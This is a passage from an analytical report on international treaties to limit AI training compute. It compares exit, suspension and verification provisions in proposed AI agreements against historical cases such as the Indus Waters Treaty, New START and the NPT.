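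An earlier version of the draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a nearly identical withdrawal article but a different council. That council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and makes most decisions by majority vote, so no single country could protect itself with a veto. In the later draft, Scher and colleagues gave the United States and China more control because no agreement would work without them, but this also makes the exit rules harder to enforce against those two countries.

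### Finke's assumptions and criteria

Finke also starts from a limit on training compute, but assumes fewer means of enforcing it. The parties cannot switch off each other's chips, so a party that breaks the agreement mainly loses reputation. Some countries outside the agreement can also develop frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the time, though less well. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but they also expect it to bring large economic gains.

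Much of the paper is about when the parties should relax the limit. Finke imagines that they would raise it in steps, each after some condition had been met, and proposes four criteria for choosing the conditions. In order of importance, they are:

- **Accuracy:** the condition reflects whether the parties have really dealt with the risks, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- **Sovereignty:** a country has a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks and benefits of AI.
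- **Verifiability:** all the parties can tell whether the condition holds.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Finke grades seven options against these criteria:

| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
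| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The grades are rough judgements and not entirely consistent. The paper rates the precedent for having no condition as low in its text but medium in its table.

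Preparedness means progress in AI safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It is the only option with a high grade for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an AI system whose developers paid people to try to get harmful answers from it. In 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Countries that had relaxed a treaty's limits because of the first result would have done so too soon.

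Counting incidents is easier, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately. A lack of incidents under the limits would also be weak evidence that AI development would be safe without those limits.

### Five years and four months

Finke recommends that the parties limit compute immediately and decide later when to relax the limit, because nobody can yet specify a good condition for doing so. They would set up an organisation to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If they had not agreed on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke bases this plan on the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research and led to binding limits two years later, but the AI agreement would have binding limits from the start.

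A country could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke derives this figure from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The parties would need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is twelve months, but builders have completed one frontier facility in about four, and the notice period matches this faster case. It is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites.

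In this calculation, four months is the longest notice period that still protects a country that wants to leave. If the period were longer, an outsider might finish its data centre while the parties were still bound. The twelve-month period in Article XV is meant to protect the countries that stay, so the two proposals set the notice period for opposite reasons.

Even four months may be too long for Finke's purpose, because a government would have to detect the construction on its first day and give notice immediately. Finke acknowledges that faster construction or a reliable way to predict or prevent an outsider's growth in compute would change the result. A limit on compute alone does not slow improvements in algorithms, which could also help an outsider catch up with a smaller data centre. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level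 of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, the same capability would need about 1/240 as much computing.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The paper cites the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, and the controversy over withdrawals from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The naval treaty is a weak precedent for omitting an exit clause, because any party could end it after about fourteen years by giving two years' notice, as Japan did. But an agreement that expires after five years needs an exit clause less than the open-ended Indus treaty does.

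Finke mentions Russia's suspension of New START but does not recommend a rule on suspension.

### Would a great power accept Article XV?

Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept Article XV soon. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, but expect that leaders who understood the danger would act. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests reaching the agreement in stages. The two countries would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials, and later negotiate limits on training. The incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 would come early in this process.

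Some American analysts oppose going much further. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations like those for an arms control treaty. NIPP (2026), a US think tank, argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their burdens, so international AI rules would mainly disadvantage the United States. Article XV, which takes chips away from a country that leaves openly, would not reassure someone with this view, because a country that stays and cheats keeps its chips unless the others catch it.

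The clause is also unlikely to work against a great power that has signed the treaty. If the United States withdrew, it would have to give up its chips while China kept its own under monitoring. A government might accept this when signing because it feared its rival's departure more than it valued its own freedom to leave. But by the time it wanted to leave, it would believe its supreme interests were in danger, and would probably want to keep its most powerful computers. The remaining countries would then have to consider using force against a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues' examples of military action against weapons programmes are Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons.

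Article XV would also be of little use in Finke's scenario. A party threatened by an outsider would have to wait a year and then leave without its chips. It would do better to stop the outsider through sanctions or force, or to persuade the other Council member to raise the limits for everyone. That could work if the United States and China were united and the outsider was much weaker, as Scher and colleagues expect.

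Finke's agreement would be easier to sign because a country would give up less control. Finke argues that a country is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom, especially if nobody can switch off its chips. This is a good argument against relying on Article XV, although an easy exit may leave the other parties with little protection.

### Would four months leave time to respond?

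Four months would probably be enough to start serious talks. North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the NPT within that treaty's three months.

Four months' notice would not be enough to keep a departing power from moving ahead. Finke does not require the country to give up any chips, and limits training compute to roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The United States could exceed that limit by combining several data centres it already has, and could use the notice period to prepare the data and methods for a larger run. Even if a departing country did have to give up its chips, four months would be tight. Scher and colleagues allow almost that long just for countries to register their chips and move them into monitored facilities.

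The other parties would most likely give notice too. They could easily argue that a rival's withdrawal was an extraordinary event, and if they acted quickly, they would be free of the limit only days after the first country. The notice period would thus prevent one party from gaining a head start of several months, but a single notice could end the whole agreement in little more than four months.

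The five-year term creates a similar problem on a known date. Finke warns that if AI developers were confident the parties would not renew the agreement, they could use the time before it expired to prepare for faster development. A government that wanted the limits to end could refuse to extend them. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the United States and China must both agree to relax the limits, so either can keep them in place. Scher and colleagues also think a five-year pause might be too short to make superintelligence safe.

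### A slowdown that relies on audits

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published another proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. It recommends a deal between the major powers that includes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Companies in several countries would keep working towards superintelligence, but slowly and with far more openness about their work.

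Plan A relies heavily on audits. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each country would be able to monitor at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips, so neither could secretly train dangerous AI. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a shared fear of AI does not settle who keeps the technological lead or who may inspect sites linked to the military. The United States might reject concessions that would attract China, and China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

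Audits are also better at exposing secret violations than at preventing open ones, a limitation that Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their own plan. A government that announced a suspension could send the auditors home and keep its chips, and the other country would then know less about how the chips were being used.

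## How far the river case carries over to AI

A government that sent AI auditors home but kept its chips would be acting much as India did when it stopped sharing river data. The table lists, by date, six disputed cases in which a state suspended or left a treaty, including India's.

| Case | Exit clause | Main reason given | Notice | What stopped | What continued | Lawfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
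| Hungary, Danube dams, 1989–92 | No | Environmental danger | Six days for the 1992 termination | Work on Hungary's dams | Talks, for a time | Unlawful (International Court of Justice, 1997) |
| North Korea, NPT, 2003 | Yes, three months | Hostile US policy and an IAEA resolution | One day, relying on a notice paused in 1993 | All performance | Nothing | No court ruling; many members do not recognise the exit |
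| Russia, New START, 2023 | Yes, three months | American support for Ukraine | None; formal note a week after the announcement | Inspections, data, meetings | Weapons limits, by Russia's account | No court ruling; "legally invalid" according to the United States |
| India, Indus Waters Treaty, 2025 | No | Terrorism, changed circumstances, refusal to renegotiate | None | River data, inspections, meetings | Most of the flow; brief flood alerts | Unlawful (Court of Arbitration, 2026) |
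| Iran, nuclear safeguards, 2025 | Only by leaving the NPT | Attacks on its nuclear sites | None | Reports on nuclear material; access to bombed sites | NPT membership; some inspections until early 2026 | No court ruling; non-compliance according to the IAEA's board |
| Ukraine, landmine ban, 2025 | Yes, six months, but not during a war | Russia's invasion and use of mines | None; notice came a day after the start | The ban on making, storing and using mines | Mine clearance | No court ruling; other members say the treaty does not allow suspension |

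All six states gave little or no notice. Hungary gave the most, six days, unless North Korea's paused notice of 1993 counts. Only the treaties that Hungary and India left had no exit clause. India and Russia complained about matters outside the treaty's subject, while Hungary and Ukraine complained about the dams and mines their treaties covered.

North Korea, Russia, India and Iran were all under continuing monitoring, which in each case broke down before the government announced its decision. North Korea expelled its inspectors, the pandemic interrupted visits to Russia, India stopped sending data while it pressed for new terms, and bombing drove the agency's staff out of Iran. Parties to an AI agreement would have reason to treat a lapse in routine checks as a warning, even if the lapse had an innocent cause.

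Judges ruled on two of the six cases and found the step unlawful both times. Two rulings are too few to establish a pattern. The table also includes only steps that another government disputed, so it cannot show how often states suspend treaties without other governments objecting.

### Who is harmed when performance stops

India is upstream, so it can harm Pakistan without suffering equal harm. Millions of people in Pakistan rely on the western rivers for drinking water and farming, and DW notes that farms in Punjab and Sindh provinces are central to the country's food supply. Pakistan has little water to withhold in reply. Pakistan (2025) told the Court of Arbitration that India already uses its whole share and runs the eastern rivers dry.

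Under an agreement to limit AI, each party's main contribution is its own restraint. If China suspended a cap on training, the United States could stop observing it too, and treaty law would probably allow this as a response to a material breach. China would be free of the cap but would lose the benefit of US restraint. Pakistan has no comparable way to deter India from suspending the Indus treaty.

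The prospect of an unrestricted race would not deter both sides equally. The United States would start that race ahead of China, and a government confident in its lead might not fear the end of the limit. Concern about the technology could restrain both countries, since a dangerous AI system would also threaten the state that built it. But a government about to suspend the limit has probably decided that falling behind is the greater danger.

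A state could suspend only the inspections and hope that its rival would still keep to the limits. When Russia did this under New START, the United States could safely keep to the weapons limits because a few extra warheads would have made little difference. American officials would find it harder to keep to the limits of an AI agreement if a secret training run might give China a decisive lead. Their decision would depend heavily on what they could learn without inspectors.

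### What outsiders can see of AI training

Pakistan's gauges at Marala measure the Chenab directly, so they record a sudden change even when India sends no data. No equivalent instrument exists for AI training, so outsiders can only look for what it requires, mainly buildings, electricity and chips.

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city, according to Scher and colleagues. Satellite images show the buildings and the transmission lines that supply them. Even public images show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need similar amounts of power.

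A determined government might still conceal a large data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state could perhaps use similar reactors to power such a site off the public grid. It could also build underground, where analysts might detect the construction but be unable to tell whether it was for a data centre.

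Investigators would have far more small data centres to check than large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to detect secret AI computing, cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Investigators would have to distinguish mid-size data centres from large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses, which also draw power around the clock, and small sites have no distinctive power signature.

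These small sites matter if the limit is as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and ignoring the power needed for cooling, a 0.1-megawatt site could run about 77 H100s. At the chip speed given in the draft, they would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about five months. A 10-megawatt site would reach it in a day and a half. Outsiders could more easily monitor compliance with a higher limit, since a run of 10²⁶ operations would take the 10-megawatt site about five months.

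Power use is also becoming a less reliable sign of AI training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the amount of computing chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. Over five years, the length of the agreement Finke recommends, this would cut the electricity needed for a given training run by about nine-tenths. Developers are getting better at spreading training across many small clusters, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). If thousands of consumer devices could train a model together, methods that track specialised AI chips would miss the training.

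Outsiders also cannot easily learn what a known data centre is doing. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates in a distinctive pattern, but *How to Catch a GPU* notes that this traffic stays on the site's internal network. A data centre visible in satellite images could be used to answer customers' questions one week and to break the limit the next. Pakistan has a milder version of this problem, because its gauges show that the river's flow has changed but not why.

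Records and informants could fill part of the gap. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors, and they expect that even classified government projects got their chips through traceable channels at some point. Suppliers of other specialised equipment could also help, and infrared images might reveal a hidden site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also lists spies, leaks and whistleblowers, which it describes as feasible within a year. But sales records don't show what buyers did with their chips, and a state that suspended an agreement could stop supplying new records.

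Losing inspections would probably do more damage under an AI agreement than it has on the Indus. The gauges at Marala recorded the low water of December 2025 as it happened, but a forbidden training run might leave no outside sign until someone used the finished model.

### How much time the other side has

India needs years to build the infrastructure to divert water on a large scale, so Pakistan has had time to object and go to court. The Court of Arbitration ruled on the suspension sixteen months after India announced it.

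Sixteen months is a long time in AI. Builders have completed a large data centre in about four months, and a state that already had enough chips would not need to build anything. If the trend that Scher and colleagues cite continued, the computing needed for a given capability would also fall by more than three-quarters in that time. A court might rule only after the suspending state had finished the training run that the other side wanted to prevent.

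Interim orders are quicker, but may be too slow for AI disputes. The order on the Ratle dam came at least five months after Pakistan asked for it, and could still be useful because India had much of the concrete left to pour. A training run that began on the day of a similar request might end before the judges issued their order.

How quickly a state gains from suspending an agreement depends on what the agreement limits. Advanced chip factories take years to build, so a state that suspended limits on chip-making would gain an advantage slowly, much as India does by building dams. Suspending limits on training would give the other side far less warning.

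### What a state could undo later

A countermeasure must be reversible as far as possible. India could reverse some of what it has done by resuming meetings and handing over the missing river data. A finished dam would be harder to undo, and ThePrint reports that this was one reason for the limits on concrete at Ratle.

A trained model is easier to destroy than a dam, but its destruction is harder to prove. Anyone with a satellite image could confirm that a dam had been demolished. A model consists largely of numbers in computer files, which engineers can delete or copy to another site. If a state trained a forbidden model and later returned to the agreement, it could delete the files in front of inspectors, but they could not be sure that no copy remained. The state's researchers would also keep what they had learned.

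The advantage from a forbidden model might also last. A model normally loses its lead as competitors release better ones, but if everyone else observed the limit, the forbidden model could stay ahead for years.

The difference affects how a wronged party could lawfully respond. If one state stopped sending data about its chips, the other could withhold its own data and resume later, as the United States offered to do under New START. Training a model above the limit would be much harder to defend as a countermeasure, because nobody could reliably restore the earlier situation. The wronged party would do better to suspend the limit under the rule on material breach, which does not require the response to be reversible.

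The tribunal's objection that the suspension would impair India's human rights obligations would apply less well to an AI agreement. People need the river's water, but ending a limit on AI training would not immediately deprive anyone of a basic necessity.

### Would an AI limit survive a war?

An armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, according to articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2011. The Geneva law professor Lucius Caflisch explains in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* that lawyers applying them first check whether the treaty has a rule for wartime, and then interpret its text in the usual way. If that gives no answer, they weigh factors such as the treaty's subject, the number of parties, and the scale and length of the conflict. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2011 but postponed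 a decision on their final form.

The International Law Commission's *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2011) includes an annex listing twelve kinds of treaty whose subject implies that they continue in wartime, at least in part. Pakistan relied on three of them: treaties on international watercourses, on permanent regimes and on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Arms control is not on the list, so an agreement limiting AI would probably lack the presumption that helped Pakistan. That help is modest anyway, since the document calls these presumptions "weak and rebuttable" and acknowledges that state practice on waterways is far from simple.

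Some AI agreements might fit another category. A ban on certain uses of AI in combat would probably belong to the law of armed conflict, which is designed to apply in war. A limit on training also restricts what states develop in peacetime. If most countries joined, it might count as a multilateral law-making treaty, but a deal between the United States and China alone would not. The deal's clauses on settling disputes might survive separately, because the Commission accepts that the presumption may cover only some of a treaty's provisions.

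A government at war could argue that an AI limit does not apply in wartime if the text does not mention war. The US Defense Department's general counsel made a similar argument in 1963 about that year's treaty banning most nuclear tests, in an opinion that the International Law Commission cites. The counsel wrote that treaties outlawing weapons in wartime normally do so expressly. This one did not, so the counsel presumed that it did not prohibit using nuclear weapons in war. The landmine ban leaves less room for this argument because its wording covers all circumstances.

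A state can also argue self-defence. Under Article 14 of the Commission's articles, a state defending itself against an attack may suspend a treaty to the extent that performing it is incompatible with that defence. Article 15 prevents an aggressor from benefiting in a similar way. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice doubted that states had meant to give up self-defence when they signed environmental treaties.

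If the United States and China went to war, each would probably claim to be defending itself and to need better AI. Caflisch notes that Article 15 requires the UN Security Council to have determined who the aggressor is, and both countries can veto its decisions. A state relying on Article 14 would still have to show that it could not defend itself while observing the limit. That would be difficult if a new model was unlikely to be ready before the war ended.

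The draft by Scher and colleagues lets parties strike a violator's data centres. A strike could start an armed conflict, and the country under attack could then cite self-defence as a reason to suspend the agreement. The attackers would reply that that country had accepted such strikes when it signed.

### Two pleas of changed circumstances

No court has ruled on an AI treaty, so applying the Indus ruling to one involves some guesswork. India's plea of changed circumstances failed three tests, which concerned foreseeability, the basis of the parties' consent and the effect on their duties. Pakistan argued that a state must also raise the matter within a reasonable time, and said it knew of no state that had won with this plea before an international court.

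Pakistan also argued that the Indus treaty was like a boundary treaty because it permanently divided rights to the rivers, so no change of circumstances could justify suspending it. That argument would be hard to make about a temporary limit on computing, so a state could at least cite changed circumstances as grounds for suspending it.

A government might plead that AI had advanced unexpectedly, for example that a new training method had made the limit useless or that a breakthrough had made powerful AI safe. Foreseeability would be a serious obstacle. Pakistan cited the 1927 and 1950 editions of a hydroelectric handbook to show that better dam technology was foreseeable in 1960, and a 1950 article in *Scientific American* to show the same for climate change. A state opposing an AI plea would have far more to cite, including published forecasts of rapid progress. The government's chances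 would improve if judges asked whether the parties had actually foreseen the particular advance.

A safety breakthrough might pass the test of consent. The parties would have accepted the limit because they believed that AI beyond it was dangerous, and that belief is more central to the bargain than population growth was to the Indus treaty. But the plea would probably fail because the breakthrough would not change the duties themselves. A ban on training above 10²⁴ operations would still forbid the same training. The parties would give up more benefits by obeying it, but in the Danube case lower profits did not amount to a radical change in the parties' duties.

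The duties could become heavier if the parties kept lowering the limit as training required less computation. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, holding the permitted capability constant for ten years would mean cutting the limit from 10²⁴ operations to less than 2 × 10¹⁹, which one H100 can perform in under five hours. A rule that once restricted only serious AI developers would then affect anyone with a single advanced chip. Although that looks like a radical change, parties that had agreed on a procedure for lowering the limit would have foreseen the need to lower it, just as the Danube treaty's environmental clauses showed that its parties expected new knowledge.

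The other plea, that a state outside the treaty is catching up, is stronger. The parties might never have accepted the limit if they had thought an outsider could overtake them, and this is easier to argue if they recorded the assumption in the text. The effect of the limit would also change, because it would hold the parties back while someone else moved ahead, as well as keeping them level with each other. A sceptical court could reply that their duties were the same and only the disadvantages had grown. Ukraine's argument about Russia and landmines has a similar weakness.

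Whether the change was foreseen would depend partly on the exit clause. If the treaty had one because an outsider might catch up, as Finke recommends, a party could hardly call that event unforeseen, but it could withdraw by giving notice. If the parties had left the clause out because they saw no such rival, an outsider's success would surprise them. The plea would be strongest in a treaty that offered no other way to leave unilaterally. Even then, opponents could point out that researchers had discussed the possibility before anyone signed.

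The state's own conduct could also defeat the plea. If it had sold the outsider advanced chips in breach of the treaty, it could not base the plea on the result. If it had watched the outsider build data centres for two years and said nothing, it might have lost the right to object.

The parties might not need the plea. An outsider close to overtaking one of them would usually threaten the others too, so they could agree to suspend the treaty or raise its limit. The plea would matter mainly when they disagreed, for example because the outsider was an ally of one party. The state that felt threatened would then have to decide whether to wait for a ruling while the outsider kept building.

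## Treaty terms that would make suspension harder

Drafters of a treaty limiting AI would first have to decide how easy it should be to leave. Strict exit terms may keep members in for longer, but a member with no lawful way out may declare the treaty on hold, as India did. Research on older treaties gives some support to both strict and lenient terms.

### How strict should the exit be?

The American law professor Laurence Helfer argues in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that an exit clause works like an insurance policy. Governments cannot know when they sign a treaty whether it will serve them well, and being able to leave makes joining less risky. More of them therefore join, and they can agree to more demanding obligations. But once the treaty is in force, a member may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and members that fear this have less reason to invest in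 complying.

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. States had left only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945. Still, they had withdrawn from a treaty about once every ten days since 1975, so withdrawal is uncommon but not extraordinary. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, which covers treaties in the UN's archive from 1919 to 2019, found more than 4,800 withdrawals. States left security agreements less often than economic, labour and environmental ones. The countries most prone to leave were often those most involved in international cooperation, such as Canada and Sweden.

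These counts do not show that exit clauses lead to deeper commitments, because Helfer left out treaties without an exit clause and the data therefore have no comparison group. The data also exclude two-party treaties, and an AI limit agreed between the United States and China might be one.

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied a random sample of 142 treaties, most of them between two states. According to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*, they found an exit clause in 60 per cent. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not, so an AI limit without an exit clause would not be unusual. Notice periods were longer where members had a reason to cheat. Members more often had to wait some years before they could leave where the worry was that a government would later go back on its word. An AI limit would raise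 worries about both cheating and governments going back on their word.

Governments also seem to demand stricter terms from partners they trust less. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded the exit rules of 2,536 investment treaties, which protect companies that invest abroad. Democracies that exported capital locked autocracies in for longer than other partners, although this also bound the democracies for longer. By the same logic, American negotiators would want strict exit rules in a treaty with China limiting AI, and would have to accept those rules themselves.

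Between 1995 and 2021, states unilaterally ended 176 investment treaties, and India accounted for 75 of them. India therefore often uses exit clauses when it has them, which makes it more likely that the lack of one influenced its decision on the Indus. The comparison is loose, because much less depends on an investment treaty than on a river.

*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) presents an economic model in which governments are unsure about their future domestic politics, and the depth of their cooperation affects how likely one of them is to leave. The possibility of exit makes it best for them to start with shallower cooperation, but never so shallow that nobody would ever leave. This conflicts with Helfer's argument less than it seems to, because that argument is about a legal right to leave, while the model is about the risk that a state will go back on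 the agreement, which exists whatever the text allows.

The case for strict terms is stronger for AI than for most subjects because one country's departure could restart a race. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A country that kept to the limit after its rival left could lose its lead within a typical notice period.

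Strict treaty terms do not stop a determined state from leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, although neither organisation's charter provided for withdrawal. According to Helfer, these states came back within a few years and accepted that they had only stopped participating for a time. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 488 exits from such organisations since 1914 and also describe them as often temporary. This is less reassuring for AI, because Indonesia returned to much the same United Nations, whereas a country that returned to an AI limit after three years would still have whatever it had trained in the meantime.

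An exit clause with a long notice period is probably better than none, since it gives a dissatisfied member a lawful way to leave. But Russia and Iran suspended treaties that had exit clauses, so a treaty also needs terms that deal with suspension directly.

### A clause that permits some suspensions

An escape clause lets a state temporarily suspend its treaty duties. The average agreement has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause, according to Barbara Koremenos's *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), which draws on a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security.

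In an AI treaty, the clause might let a party suspend inspections at a named site for up to 60 days if an attack or accident made visits unsafe. The party would have to show evidence, keep reporting on its chips, and get the other side's consent for any extension. No other suspension would have legal effect. The clause should not allow a party to suspend the training limit itself, because a large data centre could finish a forbidden model during even a short pause.

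Such a clause would have covered Iran's position in July 2025 fairly well. Iran could lawfully have kept inspectors out of the bombed halls for two months, but would still have had to say where its uranium was. The clause would not have covered India's suspension, because none of India's complaints concerned a temporary danger and its letter set no end date. India could not have relied on the treaty's silence, and would have had to defend its decision against a text that plainly excluded it.

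Experience with escape clauses is mixed. From 1947 to 1994, the main world trade agreement let a member raise barriers temporarily if imports were seriously injuring its producers. If the member did not offer compensation, the others could withdraw trade concessions of equal value. Helfer reports that members used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but compensation and retaliation dwindled until they hardly mattered. Members later relied more on challenging doubtful claims before the World Trade Organization, as when the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002.

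Human rights treaties often contain clauses that let governments suspend some rights in an emergency. One study covering 1976 to 2007 found that the governments most likely to use these clauses were stable democracies with strong courts, and that they usually said which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments with weak courts that used the clauses generally gave no such details and kept rights suspended for years. A second study found that autocracies increased their violations during declared emergencies, including violations of rights that the treaties never allow governments to suspend.

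These findings suggest that an escape clause works best when someone in the country can hold the government to its terms. China's courts cannot do this, and American courts might not, since the conventional view is that a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress. A government could therefore use the clause as an excuse not to comply when the other side most needed it to, and then keep renewing the exemption.

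### A bar on linkage

Under a bar on linkage, no dispute about trade, territory or any other outside matter would justify failing to perform the AI treaty. The parties would also give up the right to suspend it as a countermeasure in such a dispute, as states can do by treaty.

A treaty term barring countermeasures would have changed the reasoning of the Indus ruling more than the result. The arbitrators rejected India's complaint about terrorism anyway, but such a term would have let them dismiss countermeasures without examining the conditions for them.

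A treaty that bars withdrawal for reasons unrelated to its subject has to bar suspension for such reasons too. New START's exit clause required a reason related to the treaty's subject, but this rule applied only to withdrawal, and Russia suspended the treaty instead.

The clause should also work in only one direction, protecting the AI treaty from outside disputes while still allowing sanctions against a party that breaks it. Scher and colleagues expect to draw reluctant states into their agreement with benefits such as access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, with economic sanctions. A clause that separated AI from all other subjects would rule out these forms of pressure.

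A government can get around a bar on suspending the treaty over unrelated disputes by giving a different reason. In its letter, India cited population and energy before terrorism. If China were angry about arms sales to Taiwan, it could say that American chip reports were incomplete, and showing that this was a pretext might take months.

### Scheduled renegotiation

A ban on linking the treaty to other disputes doesn't help a party whose complaint is about the treaty itself. Scheduled renegotiation would give that party a set time to seek changes. The treaty could require a review every two years, and an extra one within 30 days of a listed event, such as a new training method that made the limit ineffective. Each party would have to answer the others' proposals in writing.

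A scheduled review of the Indus treaty would have removed India's complaint that Pakistan refused to negotiate. It would not have given India more water, because Pakistan could still have said no. Reviews would also weaken a later plea of changed circumstances, as the renegotiation articles in the Danube treaty weakened Hungary's.

The hardest provision to draft is the one for what happens when a review fails. If the old terms continue, the party that wants change is in India's position. If the treaty lapses, a party that wants out only has to refuse every proposal. Members of the NPT had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent, but New START expired without a successor. Finke suggests that the parties could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase. That might stop one minor member from blocking everyone, but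 it cannot help when the United States and China disagree.

### One tribunal, named in advance

India's legal case against the Court of Arbitration depends on how the World Bank set it up. An AI treaty could avoid that argument by naming in an annex the members of a single standing tribunal and substitutes who would automatically fill any empty seat. The tribunal would decide its own jurisdiction and could hear a case even if one side stayed away. Engineers would advise the tribunal rather than run separate proceedings, so neither party could ask for a rival body.

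In the Indus dispute, a standing tribunal would have removed most of India's stated objections and saved about six years, because it would have existed before the dispute began. It could also issue an interim order within days. New START had no tribunal, only a joint commission, and Russia could stop the commission's work by refusing to meet. About half of the agreements in *(Re)discovering the continent* have a provision for settling disputes, and some of those provisions only encourage friendly negotiations.

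No treaty wording can stop a government from rejecting a ruling, and India denies that any court may judge its sovereign decisions. The two leading AI powers have similar records. The United States withdrew from the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, during a case Nicaragua had brought against it. China refused to take part in the Philippines' arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the award in 2016. The two powers might never agree on such a tribunal, and an annex of names would only make disobeying a ruling harder to justify.

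### Data that continues during a suspension

The parties could agree that reporting and inspections continue during any suspension, throughout the notice period for withdrawal, and for a year after withdrawal. Investment treaties have similar "survival clauses," which protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*).

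A safer method is to put the duty to share data in a separate treaty. The United States kept sending Russia some notifications after 2023 under older agreements of this kind, but India and Pakistan had no such agreement that could have preserved the exchange of river data.

Survival clauses work for investors because investors can sue for compensation. A government that stops receiving chip data cannot get the data by suing, and even if it were compensated, it would not know what its rival is training. The clause would therefore mainly restrain a government that wanted to suspend the limit but still cared about keeping some of its promises.

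A third party could hold the data, so that each side depended less on its rival's goodwill. Meters in each large data centre would send encrypted hourly readings of power and chip use to an organisation in another country. The organisation would keep copies and alert all the parties as soon as the readings stopped. Arms control has precedents for third-party monitoring. In Koremenos's sample, 63 per cent of disarmament agreements give an international organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

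The World Bank signed the Indus treaty but does not collect river data. If it had received automatic readings from the Baglihar dam, it would have had a record of the flushing in May 2025. India could have cut the connection first, but that would have warned Pakistan that something was about to happen.

Stored data is only a starting point, however, and soon goes out of date. The IAEA can compare any future Iranian declaration with its estimate for June 2025, but that estimate does not show where the uranium is now. Both rivals would also have to trust the organisation with secrets, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of verification.

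### How often the parties would have to report

The Indus treaty allows data for each month to arrive up to three months after the month ends. If an AI treaty copied this deadline, a party that started building an undeclared data centre on 1 January would not have to report it until the end of April, about 120 days later. The fastest-built frontier data centre that Finke cites also took around four months, so the report could arrive on the day the building opened.

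The other parties would also need time to respond. If they need two weeks to check the report, two weeks to ask for an explanation, and about a month to agree on a response and begin it, the total is 60 days. To act before the data centre opens, they must have the report within 120 − 60 = 60 days of the start of construction. The longest wait for a report is the reporting interval plus the filing deadline, so the two must total no more than 60 days.

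Parties would probably not treat the first late report as a violation, since governments often file late for innocent reasons. Members of the Paris climate agreement were due to submit new national plans in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September, according to Finke. If the parties wait for one more report before they react, they lose another reporting interval. The table shows how many days remain before the data centre opens once the 60 days for a response have passed. A negative number means the response comes too late.

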